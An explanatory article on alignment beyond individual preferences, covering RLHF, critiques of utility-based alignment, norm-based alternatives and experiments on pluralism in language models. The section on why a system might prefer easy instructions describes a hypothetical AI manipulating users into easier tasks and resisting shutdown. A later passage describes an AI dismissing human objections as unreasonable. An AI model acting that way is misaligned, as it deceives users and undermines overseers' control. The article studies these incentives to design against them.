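# Pluralistic alignment and thick models of value: aligning AI beyond individual preferences

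## How AI is trained on human preferences, and who wants to go further

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Values are hard to turn into a training method, so most researchers work with preferences instead. People pick the better of two answers, and developers train the system to produce more answers like the ones people picked. Pluralistic alignment is research on systems that serve people whose values differ. Thick models of value are a proposed alternative to preferences, meant to represent what people care about and why, as well as what they choose.

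*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin et al., 2025) splits alignment into a normative part (which values a system should uphold) and a technical part (how to make it uphold them). The dispute over preferences is mostly about the normative part. But the two are hard to separate, because a training method that uses only comparisons can teach a system only the values that comparisons can express.

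### Preferences and utility functions

A preference is a ranking of one option over another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that people read such a ranking in at least three ways: as a disposition to choose the option, as liking it more, or as a considered judgement that it is better. These can conflict, as when a smoker trying to quit is disposed to take a cigarette but judges that it would be better not to. The ranking alone doesn't show which of the three it represents or the reasons behind it.

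A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, an option's expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences obey four axioms. Any two options must be comparable (completeness). Someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C (transitivity). No outcome may be so good or bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else (continuity). Mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options must not change which one is preferred (independence).

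In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Nathan Lambert calls this the result that developers rely on when they reduce human judgement to a single score. Lambert thinks essentially none of the axioms hold for the people who supply the judgements. Their preferences drift while they work, depend on how the question is framed, and can become circular when the answers are complex.

### RLHF, with two poems about a goldfish

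Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train AI on human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern by describing how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), still covers much the same stages. Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and turns it into a post-trained model, the helpful assistant that people use.

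**Demonstrations.** Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The dataset had about 13,000 prompts.

**Comparisons.** In February 2025 Lambert asked two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem is in neat rhyming couplets and ends with the ocean growing in the fish's heart. The other is looser and plays on the fish's three-second memory. Neither is correct, which is why preferences are useful here; for a maths problem a developer can simply check the answer. Suppose a labeller picks the couplets. The dataset now holds the prompt, the winner and the loser. It doesn't hold the reason, which might have been the rhyme, the mood, the length or the end of a long shift. (The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to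 36 such pairs per prompt.)

The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, *r*. The gap between two answers' scores stands for the log odds that a person will prefer the first:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model scores the couplets 1.5 and the looser poem 0.5, it predicts a 73% chance that a labeller will pick the couplets. Training minimises a loss, the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller picks the couplets and 1.31 if they pick the other poem. Either way, training raises the chosen poem's score relative to the other's, and by more when the loss is larger.

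In the optimisation stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No human takes part in this step. A penalty keeps the model close to the version trained to imitate the demonstrations, because too much optimisation produces answers that score highly by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

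Training on human preferences worked so well that labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### The choice model behind it

RLHF needs some assumption about how choices relate to what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the most common one, known as Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

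In words, the probability that a person chooses option *c* is proportional to the exponential of β times its expected utility. To get actual probabilities, compute that exponential for every option and divide each by the total. The parameter β says how reliably the person goes for the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β goes to infinity they always choose the best. Say the couplets are worth one unit of utility more than the looser poem. Then a labeller picks them 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5. With two options and β = 1 this is exactly the reward model's formula above. (Ouyang and colleagues also use the letter β, for the strength of the penalty in the last step, which is a different quantity.)

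Choices alone can't separate β from utility, because doubling β and halving all the utilities leaves every probability the same. If labellers split 60 to 40 over the goldfish poems, they may be careful people with a weak preference, careless people with a strong one, or two camps that are each sure of their choice. The reward model learns the same reward gap of about 0.4 in all three cases, and training then pushes everyone's poems towards couplets.

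In *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that RLHF fits the "average" human preference and so treats variation between people as noise, when it is information. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues, who trained InstructGPT, wrote that they had aligned it to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values in any broader sense.

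Newer methods change parts of this process but still use comparisons. Direct preference optimization drops the separate reward model and trains the model directly on the compared pairs. In Constitutional AI, as Levine and colleagues describe it, developers write down principles and the model revises its own answers to follow them. Further answers are then judged against the same principles to train a reward model. Lambert adds that companies have moved away from the original aim of RLHF and now use it more to make models effective than to align them with anybody's preferences.

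### Thick and thin concepts

A thin concept, such as "good", "better" or "preferable", evaluates and does little else. A thick concept both evaluates and describes. Calling someone honest praises them and also describes their behaviour in a way that other people can check. Health, beauty and humour are also thick concepts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count "preference" as very thin, and since a utility function only represents preferences, it is just as thin.

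The standard example in this literature is social media. Someone opens an app because they want connection with their friends. The app has no measure of connection, so it logs the time they spend scrolling, and its recommender system picks whatever lengthens that time. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the wish for connection becomes an engagement metric for the recommender, daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue for the market. An evening spent writing to an old friend looks the same in the log as an equally long evening of watching strangers' videos, and if the videos last longer, they count as the stronger preference. "Connection", as a thick concept, has conditions that scrolling can fail to meet, such as the involvement of another person. A system that represented those conditions could distinguish the two evenings.

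A defender of preferences could reply that the problem is how the preference was measured, and that asking the user the next morning which evening they would rather have had would give the right answer. That seems correct for this case. But the user's answer doesn't include the reason for their preference, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a system needs that reason to predict what the person would endorse in a situation nobody has asked about.

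### The people

Taylor Sorensen, Yejin Choi and their co-authors came mainly from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Choi has since joined Stanford HAI). They study how one language model can serve people who disagree. Their paper defines three kinds of pluralism a model might have, along with benchmarks to measure them.

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton ask what should replace preferences as the target of alignment. They oppose the "preferentist approach", which they summarize in four theses about human choice, rationality and whom an AI should satisfy. Their paper appeared in a philosophy journal and is largely philosophical, though Zhi-Xuan is a computer scientist, now at the National University of Singapore.

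These aims differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests. A model can exactly reproduce the spread of answers in an opinion poll without representing anyone's reasons for them. An assistant could also follow excellent norms for its role and still give everyone the same answer.

The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, extends alignment to companies, markets and governments as well. Joe Edelman, Ryan Lowe and Oliver Klingefjord of the institute were core contributors to the *Full-Stack Alignment* paper, as were Zhi-Xuan and Franklin. Edelman has a background in technology products, and the podcast Clearer Thinking credits him with metrics of meaning used at CouchSurfing, Facebook and Apple. Lowe, the paper's corresponding author, helped make RLHF the standard method as a team lead on InstructGPT and is now working on a replacement.

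The Washington group connects to the others through Sydney Levine, a psychologist who also signed the full-stack paper. Choi, Zhi-Xuan and Franklin co-wrote her 2025 paper on contractualism, the view that fair agreement among the people affected is what justifies a norm. Levine also wrote *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2025) with Liwei Jiang, Sorensen and Choi. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* counts more than 30 researchers. *Aligning to context*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of the field, covers the institute, Zhi-Xuan and Franklin, but puts the effort at about five full-time people.

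### How common is the practice they criticise?

All of these authors treat preference-based alignment as the norm. Sorensen's doctoral thesis, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), adds that most earlier work assumes preferences are "monolithic", or the same for everyone. A research brief from the Technical University of Munich (IEAI, 2026) says that most widely deployed systems are aligned to preferences, citing Zhi-Xuan and colleagues.

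*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research literature on value alignment. The team, which includes researchers at Google Research and Google DeepMind, started with four highly cited papers, including the InstructGPT paper. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these four, sorted them by citation count, removed those that mention value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Five of the co-authors read the papers, and two of them answered 13 questions about each one. They discussed many of their disagreements, but not all.

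| Question | Result | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper define or describe values? | 79% do not | 75% |
| Does it treat values as measurable? | 90% do | 89% |
| Are values preferences or principles? | 82% preferences, 9% principles | 86% |
| Does it use utility maximisation? | 87% do | 84% |
| Does it say whose values? | 91% do not | 80% |
| Is its account of values thin or thick? | 66% thin, 3% thick | 53% |

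Only 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of people who had rated answers, and the number was usually below 100.

The rows on preferences and utility describe this sample fairly reliably, but the last row does not. Smart and colleagues report agreement of around 85% overall, but the rates they list for individual questions range from 51% to 89% and average about 70%. Krippendorff's alpha for thin versus thick was 0.07, on a scale where 0 means annotators agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 means they always agree. Smart and colleagues also define "thick" differently from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, using it to mean situated in a particular society, an idea they take from anthropology.

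The choice of starting papers matters more. All four are about human feedback or AI assistants, so the papers that cite them will lean heavily towards RLHF, which is designed to maximise a reward. Smart and colleagues say the 87% is unsurprising for this reason. The review is good evidence about the research that grew up around RLHF until 2024, but much weaker evidence about alignment research as a whole, a good deal of which doesn't involve collecting preferences. The missing definitions do seem to be a wider problem, since *Understanding the process of human AI value alignment*, a separate review of 172 papers, begins with the complaint that researchers often use the term imprecisely.

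Some of the 94 papers leave values undefined on purpose. Smart and colleagues quote a 2018 paper that presents its method as neutral between ethical theories, so long as people supply enough feedback. They also quote a 2023 paper that assumes a superhuman AI researcher can be aligned well enough to avoid catastrophe without anyone first settling what human values are. For these researchers, much of the appeal of learning from feedback is that they don't have to define values. Their position is reasonable if preferences carry the information a system needs, but a count of papers can't show whether they do.

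## The argument against preferences as the target, and the case for roles and norms

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (*Philosophical Studies*, November 2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues divide the preferentist approach into four theses, object to each and suggest a replacement. They cover a lot of ground quickly and don't claim to settle any single point.

| Thesis | Main objection | Replacement |
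|---|---|---|
| People act roughly as if they maximise a utility function | People make systematic mistakes, and some of their values share no common scale | Models of how people weigh distinct values with limited time and thought |
| Rational agents, including advanced AI, must maximise expected utility | Rationality doesn't require a complete ranking of outcomes | Systems that rank outcomes only within a task |
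| Aligning AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences | Preferences change, conflict and depend on other people | The standards of a good assistant |
| Aligning AI with many people means satisfying their combined preferences | Comparing preferences between people needs a justification that utility theory can't supply | Norms that the people affected agree on |

Most alignment methods, including RLHF, assume at least two of these.

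### Values without a common scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate incommensurable values with a person who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. The person may be unable to rank the two options, yet not think them equally good. If the options were equally good, a small improvement to one, such as a slightly higher salary in the new country, would make the person prefer it. If the person still can't rank them, they have a preferential gap. A utility function can't represent this gap because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

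The paper instead models human choice in three stages: evaluate, commensurate, decide. In the emigration case, one procedure ranks the countries by political freedom and another by security. The second stage combines these rankings in a way that suits the context, though the combined ranking may be incomplete. The person then acts on the resulting ranking. When people buy groceries, they trade price against quality easily enough that the second stage gives a complete ranking, so a utility function is a reasonable model of their choices.

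The model also keeps the reasons for a choice. If the richer country starts to hold free elections, a system that has a record of why the person stayed in their home country can predict that they may now leave.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose this but don't test it. Choices alone may not contain enough information to recover the stages, so they suggest that language models could supply the meaning of words such as "honest" and "helpful". A defender of reward models could answer that a large neural network already learns complicated features of this kind and can weigh them differently in different contexts. That seems right, but a single score still leaves out the gaps and the reasons, so the remaining dispute is about those.

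Mistakes also make it hard to infer what people want from what they do. A person who loses at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour doesn't rule out the second possibility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would add the assumption that people make sensible use of limited time and memory. Under that assumption, a blunder made in seconds is weak evidence of what someone wants compared with a decision made after long thought.

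### Does rationality require complete preferences?

Even if people have gaps, a well-designed AI system perhaps shouldn't. The usual argument for this is the money pump. Suppose an agent has a gap between anchovy and mushroom pizza. It starts with a whole anchovy pizza and accepts a swap for mushroom, since it has no preference between them. For the same reason, it then swaps the mushroom pizza for an anchovy pizza with a slice missing. It now has a strictly worse pizza than it started with, and got nothing in return.

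The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that the agent can avoid this by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the whole anchovy pizza, it refuses the damaged one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this reply, along with a formal version by Sami Petersen, and conclude that rational agents may have incomplete preferences. The disagreement is over whether past choices should count. Johan Gustafsson, who gives the most extensive money-pump argument, relies on the principle that only the options still ahead matter, which Thornley's rule violates.

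*Why Not Subagents?*, a forum essay whose author had earlier defended incomplete preferences, argues that such preferences do lead to dominated strategies, which are plans worse than another available plan. The agent can be pictured as two subagents, one for each pizza, each with a veto over swaps. Before they know which swaps will come up, the subagents can often agree on a bargain that gives both a better chance of getting what they want. An agent that keeps such bargains behaves as if its preferences were complete.

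Zhi-Xuan, posting as xuan, answered with the example of two people dying on a desert island who know that a boat may come and save only one of them. Without altruism, neither would agree to a deal in which only the other is rescued. xuan thinks the essay's argument works in some environments but fails for irreversible choices between incommensurable options, such as how to live or what kind of society to have. The example is weakened by the fact that both people might well agree to a lottery that gives each a chance of the seat. It still shows that the bargain depends on what the agent expects to happen, so rationality doesn't require completeness in every environment.

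Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also have a fallback argument that doesn't depend on the pizza example. For many utility functions, no feasible computation produces choices that fully obey the axioms, so a real system would have to approximate. Saying that an AI will maximise some utility function also predicts very little, since even an agent that does nothing maximises one.

### Why a system might prefer easy instructions

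Gaps could also be useful in an AI system. Suppose an assistant earns a reward of 10 per step on easy instructions and 2 per step on hard ones. (These numbers are only for illustration.) The reward *R*(*s*, *c*) depends on the state of the world *s* and the context *c*, which here is the current instruction. The designers hope that users will set *c* as they like and the assistant will switch tasks. But an assistant that cares about its whole run adds up the rewards across contexts:

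$$U = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, c_t)$$

Suppose a user wants help with a hard problem for 100 steps. An assistant that helps as asked gets a reward of 2 per step, or 200 in total. If it first spends 5 unrewarded steps persuading the user to ask for something easy, which gives 10 per step, it gets 95 × 10 = 950. Persuasion yields more reward even if it takes 79 of the 100 steps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a context manipulation incentive. Resistance to shutdown is a special case, because shutdown moves the system to a context where it never gets any reward again.

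Their remedy, adapted from Thornley's work on shutdown, is to make contexts incomparable. All possible runs that have the same instructions at the same times form a group. The assistant ranks every run within a group, so it prefers a hard-task run worth 200 to one worth 150 and still tries to do the hard task well. But it doesn't rank runs from different groups. The runs worth 200 and 950 have different instructions, so the assistant prefers neither and has no reason to persuade the user to change the instructions. Making the two rewards equal would be more fragile, because any small bonus for easy tasks would bring the incentive back. When the runs are unranked, the bonus makes no difference.

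In online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that this fails if the system can plan ahead. Suppose the system has no preference between staying on a task and getting the user to change it, and does each half the time. If the task goes well 90% of the time and badly 10%, the outcomes are 45% good, 5% bad and 50% changed. The system can do better by always getting the user to change the task when it's going badly, and doing so 44.4% of the time when it's going well. The chance of a change is still 50%, but the other 50% of outcomes are now all good. The system therefore manipulates the user whenever a task goes badly, without ever comparing one task with another, which looks like a real flaw in the proposal.

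Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it's unclear how to engineer incomplete preferences at scale. Thornley and co-authors described a reinforcement learning scheme in 2024, but it may not apply to switching between contexts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also don't claim that incompleteness is necessary. A system could instead stay uncertain about what it should maximise, for example, or developers could build only bounded tools that finish a task and stop.

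That last option is harder to take now than it was in 2024, when Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote that most existing AI systems were best thought of as tools, with no representation of themselves or of the wider world. Language models now work through long tasks as agents, and Levine and colleagues, including Zhi-Xuan and Franklin, start from the expectation that AI will soon make decisions affecting people with conflicting goals. This change also makes context manipulation a more pressing problem.

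The paper also argues for using formal logics of argument and duty to check language models, because it considers their reasoning unreliable. That argument is weaker now that models reason much better. But without some theory of good moral reasoning, the only way to test a system's moral conclusions is to see whether people agree with them, which is still a reason to use these logics.

### Preferences that change or come from other people

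If a person wants a medicine only because they don't know about its side effects, an assistant can aim for what they would want if they knew. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this approach for preference changes that come from learning or reflection. They see more difficulty when people adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, or take up a new way of life. Their later preferences are no better informed than their earlier ones, so an assistant can't choose between them by asking what these people would want with more information. An assistant that serves only current preferences may also end up shifting them towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

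Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect evidence from psychology and economics that such shifts are normal. People favour a medical treatment more when its odds are given as a survival rate than as the equivalent mortality rate. After a difficult choice, they often come to value the option they chose more highly and the one they rejected less. Kanwal and Tran think most alignment work asks which values should count and neglects how they form. They want developers to measure and limit an AI system's influence on what people come to want.

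The opposite danger is that people's views stop changing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates populations whose personal assistants follow their users' past preferences, and finds that views can become locked in while the surrounding society changes. The simulation shows only that this can happen, but it happens there even though the assistants match recorded preferences exactly as intended.

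Preferences also depend on other people. Sometimes the dependence is merely practical, as when someone follows a dress code to avoid trouble. A parent's concern for a child is different, because the child's welfare is part of what the parent wants. A model could capture this by giving weight to other people's utilities, but the weights wouldn't show whether the influence was good.

### Adding people up

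The classic argument for combining preferences is John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955. Suppose every person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, everyone shares the same beliefs about how likely outcomes are, and the AI system obeys the axioms too. Suppose also that whenever everybody prefers one option, so does the system. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

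The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, since someone who didn't know which person they would be should consider each equally likely.

The theorem's mathematics is sound, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute its assumptions. A person with preferential gaps has no utility function to include in the sum. Even without gaps, someone has to decide how one person's units of utility compare with another's. That can be easy, as when weighing one person's discomfort in a mask against another's severe illness, but it's a moral judgement that the theorem doesn't supply.

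RLHF doesn't compute Harsanyi's sum anyway. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2024 that training a reward model on pooled comparisons amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. Suppose three labellers rank answer A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2. If labellers compare every pair equally often, the reward model gives B the highest score, although most of them prefer A to B. Without C, which nobody ranked first, A wins by three votes to two, so the winner depends on which other answers the developer happened to include.

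The question labellers were asked also matters. If they say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, adding up their answers may measure enjoyment fairly well, but it doesn't show whether the model should write them, since the copyright owners have a claim too. Likewise, if most labellers don't notice a certain kind of slur, the majority will label it harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people most affected by the harm, or giving copyright holders a veto.

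### The good assistant

Their positive proposal is to align each system with the standards of its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, whatever its passenger would like. For a general-purpose assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest four traits:

- It doesn't presume to know what the person wants, and doesn't carry preferences over from one context to another without good reason.
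- It recognises that some choices are hard, and helps the person make an informed choice without deciding which option is best.
- It respects the person's values, which can matter more than the immediate request, and lets them change without manipulation.
- It respects other people, and may refuse to help someone harm them.

If a user asked such an assistant about emigrating, it would describe life in each country and leave the choice to the user, whereas a system that maximised an estimated utility function would pick a country.

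Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works this way in practice. Raters don't usually say which answer they would personally enjoy. They judge which one is more helpful, truthful or harmless, so their choices are evidence about a standard. This account fits cases where the instructions spell out what a good answer is, but it's less convincing where they don't. With the two goldfish poems, rhyming doesn't make an answer more helpful, so the rater chooses by taste. If the claim is right, the proposal is less radical, because developers could keep the training method and change who writes the standards and how.

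Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take a contractualist approach, in which the people a system affects negotiate its norms. Companies and governments that would never build an AI to serve all of humanity impartially might still accept rules that benefit each of them. People can also discuss a short list of principles more easily than a ranking of every outcome. Levine and colleagues add that a fair process prevents one party from imposing its view, and they propose faster approximations for when real deliberation would take too long.

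*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) goes further in the same direction. It proposes asking how people can live together instead of talking about alignment, and judging conduct by what is appropriate in its setting.

### Do norms avoid the same problems?

A preferentist could accept nearly all of this and say that it describes what people would prefer if they were informed and had thought carefully. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly invite this reply, since they allow that a copyright veto could be a policy everyone would prefer on reflection. They answer that reflection can leave a person with several defensible sets of preferences, and that nobody knows how to compute the ideal ones. But a norm that people would hypothetically agree to involves much the same idealisation. The remaining difference is that agreeing on norms is a smaller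 task, because people can agree on how a car should drive without ranking every possible world.

Utility functions can encode norms too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that a function over whole histories can give a low value to any history with a broken promise in it, but they object that such functions are too flexible to learn. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, their behaviour fits a function that values apples more, but it also fits one that gives a value of one to exactly that sequence of purchases and zero to everything else. This is a good argument against learning an unrestricted utility function from behaviour, but it doesn't apply to writing one down with norms already in it.

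The standards of a good assistant may also be too vague. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Iason Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling object that "helpful, honest and harmless" gives incomplete guidance to systems that serve many parties in different domains, and that the usual justification for it is of the wrong kind. They too want principles that come from a fair process, so they object to the assistant ideal on its own. The four traits are more detailed, but they give no guidance for cases where respecting the user's values conflicts with respecting other people's.

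Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people can absorb preferences from oppressive social norms. The objection applies equally to a system that learns its norms from the same society. Such a system might also learn things that aren't norms at all, as in *Reading the Room* (2026), where language models copied behaviour that no norm required. Contractualists answer that only norms people could justify to one another should count. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, would make some standards non-negotiable: competence, bounded by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Lawfulness is a doubtful protection against oppressive norms, since many of them have been laws.

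People may also fail to agree on norms. Under majority rule, 60% of a population could approve norms that exploit the other 40%, while requiring unanimity might produce no norms at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can run separate systems where these do little harm to others, and that agreeing on principles is still easier than agreeing on a scale for rating all outcomes. Both points are fair, but the first doesn't help when a system seriously harms outsiders. For those cases, they rely on the hope that people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards.

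Norms change as well. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls them a moving target and suggests that everyday contact with AI may make people more accepting of AI agency. An AI system could therefore help shift the norms people use to judge it, a problem very similar to the paper's own objection to preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest using norms that people would hypothetically accept, which avoids actual negotiation but requires a person or system to model what those people would say. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D’Alessandro, 2024) shows how this could go wrong. On T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Although hardly anyone would accept a principle that led to human extinction, an AI that is certain of its moral principles, and believes they imply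 that having children is wrong, could dismiss every human objection as unreasonable. D’Alessandro concludes that much depends on which objections the AI counts as reasonable.

A less dramatic version of this problem can occur without moral certainty, when a company simulates its users' agreement and gets the answer it wanted. One safeguard is to let AI systems propose norms but require the people affected to approve them, though this brings back much of the effort that hypothetical agreement was supposed to save.

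## Experiments on language models: measuring and restoring diversity of views

People asked to approve norms for an AI system will often disagree, and a system meant to serve all of them has to represent that disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues' Roadmap defines three ways a language model could do so.

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked Americans whether the government should make gun laws stricter or protect broad Second Amendment rights. They found six distinct viewpoints. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, while about 5% saw a need for regulation but also affirmed Second Amendment rights.

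### One question, three kinds of pluralism

A model with Overton pluralism would describe all six views in one answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. This approach risks false balance, because giving a weak claim as much space as a strong one makes them look equally credible. A model could state how much support each view has, but 2024 models were bad at this.

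A model with steerable pluralism would, when asked to answer as a gun-rights supporter, give an answer that such a person would recognise as their own view. But gun-rights supporters differ among themselves, and the model may produce a stereotype instead. Developers also have to decide which perspectives users may not ask for.

With distributional pluralism, a model asked the question 100 times would argue for stricter laws about 61 times. This is useful for piloting a survey or simulating a population, but not for customer support, where a company wants predictable answers. It also requires choosing which population to match. The 61% is an American figure, and a chatbot with users all over the world has no obvious population to match.

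These aims can conflict. A model that lists all six views every time has Overton pluralism, but it doesn't match the distribution of people's answers, because very few people answer with a list.

### Three kinds of benchmark, and a jury

Most benchmarks give a model one score. Sorensen and colleagues propose three kinds that keep several scores separate. A multi-objective benchmark might report helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and rank one model above another only if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether a model can shift between weightings of such objectives on request. A jury-pluralistic benchmark estimates how much each member of a chosen group values an answer, then combines the estimates by an explicit rule.

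Suppose three jurors give answer A scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and answer B scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The Roadmap offers a family of rules for combining jurors' scores. With three jurors, whose scores are *j*₁, *j*₂ and *j*₃, it comes to:

$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{j_1^{1-\alpha} + j_2^{1-\alpha} + j_3^{1-\alpha}}{3}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The parameter α sets how much weight goes to the worst-off juror. (At α = 1 the formula divides by zero, and the geometric mean takes its place.)

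| Rule | α | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Minimum | ∞ | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The winner changes from A to B when α is about 0.4. Choosing α is a moral decision, and the benchmark at least makes that choice visible.

These rules face the same problem as Harsanyi's sum, because they require one juror's 0.9 to mean the same as another's. If the third juror gives low scores to anything they mildly dislike, the minimum rule nearly gives them a veto. Many value pluralists would also deny that even one person's values share a common scale. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that their trade-off and jury benchmarks don't fit that view.

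### What post-training did to the spread of answers

Base models are likely to be better at distributional pluralism than models trained with RLHF, because they are trained to predict their data. If 60% of the people in that data answer a question one way, the best prediction gives that answer a probability of 60%. RLHF trains a model to give answers that score well, which doesn't require keeping those proportions.

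Sorensen and colleagues tested this in 2024 on models from the LLaMA, Llama 2, Gemma and GPT-3 families, before and after post-training. They used multiple-choice questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international opinion surveys, and a personality test with 120 questions. They then measured how far each model's answers were from people's, using the Jensen-Shannon distance:

$$d(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{M(y)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y Q(y)\log_2\frac{Q(y)}{M(y)}}$$

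Here *P* and *Q* are the two distributions of answers and *M* is their average. With base-2 logarithms, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If people split 60/40 and a model splits 95/5, *M* is 77.5/22.5. The two sums are 0.11 and 0.17, and the distance is about 0.37.

| Model | US survey answers: before → after | Personality test: before → after |
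|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.37 → 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.29 → 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Post-training made the models less similar to people in every comparison except GPT-3 on the personality test. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 models by then, so it's unclear whether the "after" version of GPT-3 was trained from the "before" version.

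The base models didn't represent Americans' views well either. Japanese and American respondents were 0.26 apart on the survey questions, and every base model was further than that from the Americans.

### Some of the variety moves into single answers

If a post-trained model gives much the same answer every time, that answer might still contain several views. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) tested this in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* by comparing the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 short, open-ended questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended requests for suggestions, advice and the like.

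On the controversial questions, the chat model's answers resembled one another about twice as much as the base model's did, but they were also far longer, averaging 412 words against 37. Lake and colleagues sampled five answers per question and had GPT-4 sort them by stance. The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model presented both sides much more often. On the other set of questions, they looked for material in the base model's answers that the chat model's answers lacked, and found that base model answers with a lot of this material were usually unhelpful.

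The study finds that much of the lost variety comes back as broader single answers. But the evidence comes from one small model, and GPT-4, itself a post-trained model, judged both what was missing and what was helpful. An answer that presents "both" sides of a yes-or-no question can also still leave out many views if the public holds six. The finding doesn't help a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, because that requires the variety to be spread across answers.

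### Training for a better match

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) found the same loss of distributional pluralism in newer models and developed a way to reverse it. They collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources, including one person's survey answers, poems in a given format and random draws from a distribution. During training, a base model reads a task description followed by a shuffled series of outputs from the same source, and learns to predict each output. It has only the description when predicting the first output, so it does best by spreading probability over all the outputs that fit, in proportion to how often they occur. It can then adjust its later predictions to the outputs it has seen.

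The method worked on versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 with 8 to 14 billion parameters. In 21 comparisons on datasets kept out of training, the tuned models matched the target distribution better than the base models in 10 cases, equally well in 10 and worse in one. On GlobalOpinionQA, the divergence for Gemma was 0.094 for the base model, 0.270 for the standard post-trained model and 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning. (These numbers leave out the square root, so they can't be set beside the Roadmap's distances.)

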